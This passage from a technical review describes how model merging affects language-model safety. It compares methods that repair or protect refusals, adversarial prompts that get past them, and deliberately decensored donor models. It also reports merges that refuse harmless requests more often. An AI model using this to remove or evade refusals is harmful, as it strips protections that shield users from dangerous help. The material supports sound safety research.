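The search drives λ to 1 when w is below 1/3, which leaves a 40% unsafe rate, and to 0 when w is above 1/3, which loses the skill. λ never settles in between. If the skill and the trait have separate coefficients, any positive w drives the trait's coefficient to 0 and leaves the skill's at 1. A safety term can therefore remove a linked trait without losing the skill, but it can remove a pleiotropic trait only by removing the skill too.

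A multi-objective search keeps every merge that no other merge dominates, so the developer doesn't have to fix w in advance. *Model Merging* (2026) defines one model as dominating another if it is at least as good on every measure and strictly better on at least one. The undominated merges form the Pareto front, and the developer picks from it afterwards.

The frontier can include merges that no weighted sum would select. Suppose merge A scores 74 on accuracy and 80 on alignment, B scores 73 and 83, and C scores 70 and 97. None dominates another, so all three are on the frontier. If a point of accuracy is worth four points of alignment, the weighted sums are 376 for A, 375 for B and 377 for C, so B comes last. No other weight selects B either, because B beats A only when a point of accuracy is worth less than 3 points of alignment, and beats C only when it is worth more than about 4.7.

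Another rule, the Tchebyshev utility, can select B. It scores each merge by its largest weighted shortfall from the best value on each measure, here 74 and 97. With the same weights, that shortfall is 17 for A, 14 for B and 16 for C.

In *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging*, Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues (2026) built a search that returns a frontier. After each merge, the search updates a statistical model of how the recipe affects the scores, then tries the recipe that should expand the frontier most. They measured the frontier by its hypervolume. For two scores, this is the area covered by all score pairs above a fixed reference point that at least one merge on the frontier matches or beats. Their search had a higher average hypervolume than random search in 11 of 12 comparisons.

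Agarwal and colleagues measured instruction following, mathematics and programming, but their method would work just as well with a refusal rate. They also compared using one coefficient for the whole model with using separate coefficients for four blocks of layers. Repeating that comparison with refusal rate as one of the measures would directly test whether the trait and the skill are linked. If separate coefficients produced merges with more skill at the same refusal rate, then setting coefficients by block could separate at least part of the trait from the skill.

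In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) came close to this test. They started with adapters trained for helpfulness or safety and evolved small networks that set each adapter's coefficient separately at every layer. Each generation kept up to 20 undominated networks, chosen to maximize hypervolume. On both Llama and Qwen models, separate coefficients gave a much better frontier of helpfulness and safety than one coefficient shared by all layers.

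That suggests finer recombination can ease the conflict between the two. But these networks set new coefficients as the model processes each prompt, whereas an ordinary merge uses the same coefficients for every prompt. The shared-coefficient version also adapted, but only to a summary of the prompt, so part of the advantage may come from responding to the text in more detail.

In one example, versions along the frontier were asked how to break into a computer network. The most helpful one gave general advice on doing so and scored 0.91 for helpfulness and 0.18 for safety. A balanced version refused and suggested legitimate resources, scoring 0.65 and 0.74. The safest version just refused, scoring 0.30 and 0.79. On this prompt, the safest version was 0.05 safer than the balanced one but 0.35 less helpful, a tradeoff that a single weighted score would have hidden. The frontier also includes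 unsafe versions, and Kong and colleagues warn that anyone who has the files could choose one.

### Repairing selected layers

A developer can leave the search unchanged and try to repair a model that gained a skill but began refusing fewer dangerous requests in the same round of training. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, fine-tuned four assistants on school mathematics and medical questions, which made all of them less safe. They then blended some of the fine-tuned layers with those of an adapter trained to give safe answers to dangerous requests.

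To choose the layers, they subtracted the raw base model's weights from the assistant's, layer by layer, and called the result V. It represents what the assistant's training changed. For a fine-tuned change ΔW, they computed

ρ = cos(ΔW, CΔW), where C = VVᵀ/‖V‖

The cosine ρ is near 1 if the change lies mostly along the directions of the assistant's training, and lower otherwise. When ρ falls below a threshold τ, the layer's new change is α·ΔW + (1 − α)·ΔW_safe, where ΔW_safe comes from the safe adapter. All other layers keep their fine-tuned changes. Raising τ applies this blend to more layers, which makes the model safer but eventually reduces its skill. The best thresholds were between about 0.6 and 0.8.

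The next table gives the results for mathematics. Harmful answers are those that Llama Guard 3 flagged, as a percentage of all responses to a set of dangerous requests. The projection column is for SafeLoRA, an earlier method that projects the fine-tuned changes onto the directions in V without adding a safe adapter.

| Model | Accuracy: fine-tuned | Accuracy: SafeMERGE | Harmful: original | Harmful: fine-tuned | Harmful: projection | Harmful: SafeMERGE |
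|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.4 | 27.0 | 5.0 | 27.8 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.2 | 78.5 | 11.3 | 28.3 | 15.1 | 8.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 70.1 | 72.9 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 22.3 | 8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 77.0 | 78.4 | 14.2 | 22.1 | 19.4 | 10.1 |

On the medical task, SafeMERGE reduced harmful answers from between 12.5% and 26.0% to between 8.1% and 11.1%, and kept accuracy within a point of the fine-tuned model's. Three of the four repaired mathematics models were safer than the original assistants. This suggests that the safe adapter added new refusals as well as restoring old ones, so the result doesn't prove that the repair separated the damage from the skill.

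Projection alone is better evidence of separation, because it adds nothing to the model. It removed about three quarters of the added harm in the two Llama models, but only 42% and 34% in the Qwen models. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points at most. At least part of the damage therefore seems to be linked to the mathematics but separable from it. Ponkshe and colleagues found much less selectivity with similar subspaces, but they had deliberately mixed harmful examples into the training data. Accidental damage may be easier to undo than harm a model was trained to do.

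The size of a layer's change was a poor guide to its harm. When Djuhera and colleagues chose layers by distance instead of direction, Llama-3.1's accuracy dropped to 42.1% and 17.4% of its answers were still harmful. The layers that change a lot may be the ones that learned the task.

### Removing the refusal directions

Ma and colleagues tried a narrower repair, SubSafe-Merge, which deletes any part of a donor's task vector that lies in their refusal subspace:

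θ_merged = θ_base + Σ λ_i P⊥ f(τ_i)

P⊥ is the projection that removes the subspace's directions, and f is the merging rule. Djuhera and colleagues' projection keeps changes that resemble the assistant's training, whereas P⊥ blocks any change along a few sensitive directions.

The table shows the attack success rate after Ma and colleagues merged four donors into Qwen2.5-7B, which had a rate of 20% before merging. Overlap is the share of the donor's task vector that lies in the deleted directions.

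| Donor | Overlap | Ordinary merge (%) | SubSafe-Merge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, same recipe as the reference model | 0.99 | 46 | 18 |
| Edited, different recipe | 0.32 | 62 | 42 |
| Alpaca instructions | 0.034 | 28 | 29 |
| Decensored by ordinary training | 0.001 | 47 | 45 |

For the first donor, the repair restored the base's level of safety and left accuracy on school mathematics at 80%. With the same kind of donor on Llama, compliance with the requests fell from 31% to 18%, and mathematics accuracy was 71% instead of 69%. Reducing the donor's coefficient worked less well. At λ = 0.2, an ordinary Qwen merge still complied with about 26% of the requests.

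The donor's task vector lay almost entirely in the deleted directions, so the projection removed nearly all of it and left a model close to the base, which already scored 80% in mathematics. The unchanged score therefore shows that the projection doesn't damage skills the base already has. The experiment doesn't test whether the projection preserves a donor's skills, because this donor brought no special skill.

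Arithmetic suggests the method should also work on a donor that has both a skill and an edit that removed its refusals. The projection would remove most of the edit but keep 99.9% of the squared length of a mathematics vector with an overlap of 0.001. This is a clear case of linkage, provided someone knows how the refusals were removed.

The decensored donor matters more for hitchhiking because most donors lose their refusals through ordinary training. The repair removed only 2 of the 27 points of added harm, perhaps because the trait lies in directions that nobody has looked for. The partial repair of the second donor supports this explanation, because two edits made for the same purpose also differed greatly in direction.

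### The price of separating individual weights

*LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent skills and safety from using the same weights. It scores each weight by multiplying it by the slope of the loss, once for safety data and once for skill data, then selects the weights that rank highly in both the base model and the fine-tuned one. If the same weight is selected from two donors, it keeps its base value.

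In a merge of Mistral's assistant with a mathematics model, this last separation step reduced compliance with harmful requests from 63% to 16%, but it also reduced the share of school mathematics problems solved from 72.9% to 50.3%.

On school mathematics, the assistant alone solved 50.2% of problems and the mathematics donor 75.4%, but the merge lost almost all of that gain. On harder problems, the merge kept about a quarter of the gain, scoring 14.2% against the assistant's 9.7% and the donor's 27.3%. If the skill and the unsafe trait had used different weights, discarding the contested weights should have removed much less of the gain.

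Ma, Liu and colleagues also compared the fifth of the weights most important for safety with the fifth most important for mathematics or programming, and found considerable overlap, especially in the attention layers. This supports pleiotropy at the level of single weights. It does not contradict the separation that Djuhera and colleagues achieved between directions, because removing one direction of change from a shared weight is more selective than deleting the weight.

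### Blending in safety as a whole

The simplest repairs work without locating the trait. MergeAlign, which Thakkar and colleagues used on their medical and financial models, adds the full task vectors of an expert and an assistant to the same base. Further safety training of the medical model did worse than the merge on both medical tests and alignment. When the training could change every weight, the model scored 58.6% on the medical tests, against 61.3% for the merge, and its alignment was about 10 points lower.

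The method also made a programming model safer with little loss of skill. The mathematics model lost both skill and safety, which a trade-off between the two cannot explain. Interference between the task vectors is a more likely cause than a shared mechanism. Randomly dropping half of the changes with DARE before merging helped somewhat but did not solve the problem.

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, needed no separate safe donor. They fine-tuned an assistant on a task and then averaged the result with the assistant from before the fine-tuning:

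θ_merged = (1 − λ)·θ_assistant + λ·θ_fine-tuned

Three models were tested on reasoning, medical dialogue, programming and software tool use. Fine-tuning made the models less safe in every case. Merging often brought the attack success rate back near the assistant's while keeping or improving the new skill. It also restored much of the models' ability to follow exact instructions.

Farn and colleagues chose λ by performance on the task's validation questions, not by safety. Linkage is complete when selecting for a skill with a single coefficient, yet the chosen blend still tended to be safer than the fine-tuned donor. Task performance must have stopped improving before λ reached 1, so maximizing it did not require accepting all of the safety damage. This resembles the toy case in which the task score peaks at λ = 0.6.

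Going back to an earlier version restores refusals only if that version had them, and the raw base models that Hu and colleagues blended did not.

### Rejecting unsafe donors

A developer can also remove unsafe donors before the search begins. Hammoud and colleagues recommend testing every donor for alignment first. Rejecting a donor also removes its useful changes, much as background selection removes good variants linked to harmful ones.

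Their own results show how much accuracy screening can sacrifice. Rejecting OpenBioLLM would leave the Llama assistant, which scored 97.9 on alignment and 68.9 on biology and medicine. The TIES merge with the safety term scored 96.0 and 73.6, so rejection would gain 1.9 points of alignment and lose 4.7 points of accuracy. For the Mistral pair, rejecting MAmmoTH would gain 13.4 points of alignment and lose 4.6 of accuracy. Screening therefore looks wasteful for the Llama pair but quite reasonable for the Mistral pair.

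The loss from screening out unsafe donors grows as they become more common. Suppose only a quarter of the available medical models pass the screen, and passing is unrelated to medical skill. The best medical model then has a 75% chance of being rejected. Instead of rejecting a promising donor, a developer could repair it and test it again.

Screening needs a direct test of behaviour. Ma and colleagues tested six public Qwen models whose makers had tried to remove their refusals. Five complied with between 42% and 68% of harmful requests, but the sixth complied with only 21%, about the same as the original assistant. Screening by description would have rejected the sixth model unnecessarily, while screening by the overlap measure would have passed two of the five unsafe models, including the decensored one.

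Donors that each pass a safety test can still combine into an unsafe model, so the merge needs its own test.

### What a safety score leaves out

A search that includes a safety test in its fitness selects for passing that test. Most of these studies sent the models plainly worded dangerous requests. Ma and colleagues also measured compliance under adversarial prompting, which uses requests worded to get past a model's refusals. The table gives the attack success rate for merges with a mathematics donor at λ = 0.6.

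| Base model | Fixed prompts (%) | Adversarial prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 | 70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 22–24 |
| Phi-4-mini | 14 | 14 |

Gemma looked safest on fixed prompts but complied with most of the adversarial ones, while Phi-4-mini was no worse under adversarial prompting. The sixth base, Mistral-7B, already complied with about half of the fixed prompts, and its compliance changed little under a different adversarial test. Each adversarial figure comes from only 50 requests, so it could easily be off by several points, but not by enough to explain gaps of 50 or 60 points.

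Much of the weakness came from the base models. Without any merging, Gemma complied with 64% of the adversarial requests and Qwen2.5-7B with 76%. Qwen2.5-14B's compliance rate rose from 54% to 70% after the merge, though part of that increase may be noise. Selecting among the merges can do little about the weakness inherited from the base models, or about any other trait that all the donors share.

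Within one base, the two kinds of test agreed better. Ma and colleagues ran a second adversarial test on three bases and six merges of each. The correlation between the fixed-prompt and adversarial rates is 0.91 for the seven Qwen models, 0.93 for the seven Llama models, and close to zero for Mistral. A search that keeps the same base might therefore reduce both rates by selecting on fixed prompts, at least on some bases. The samples are small, with only two donors per base, and Qwen's best merge still complied with 28% of the adversarial requests.

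Repairs can also reduce compliance with fixed prompts without reducing it under adversarial testing. On Qwen, SubSafe-Merge reduced compliance with fixed prompts to 18%, but the repaired model complied with 74% in the adversarial test in the table, almost the same rate as the base model. A version that discarded whole layers complied with 76%. Neither Djuhera and colleagues nor Farn and colleagues tested adversarial prompts.

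Searching also makes a test less reliable because it favors merges that scored well by luck. Suppose 1,000 merges all comply with 20% of dangerous requests. On a test of 400 prompts, the luckiest would appear to comply with about 14% if their errors were independent. Agarwal and colleagues guard against this by searching on 30% of the questions and scoring the finalists on the other 70%. Kong and colleagues draw new prompts in every generation. Both methods can still miss compliance with adversarial prompts if the test doesn't include any.

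A refusal count is also flawed because a model can improve it by refusing harmless requests. Choudhary and colleagues' merges, which kept their refusals but lost most of their ability to rate harm, also refused 19% to 27% of harmless prompts, up from 7% for the original assistant. A search that counted only refusals of dangerous prompts would have ranked the DARE-TIES merge first, even though it refused harmless requests most often.
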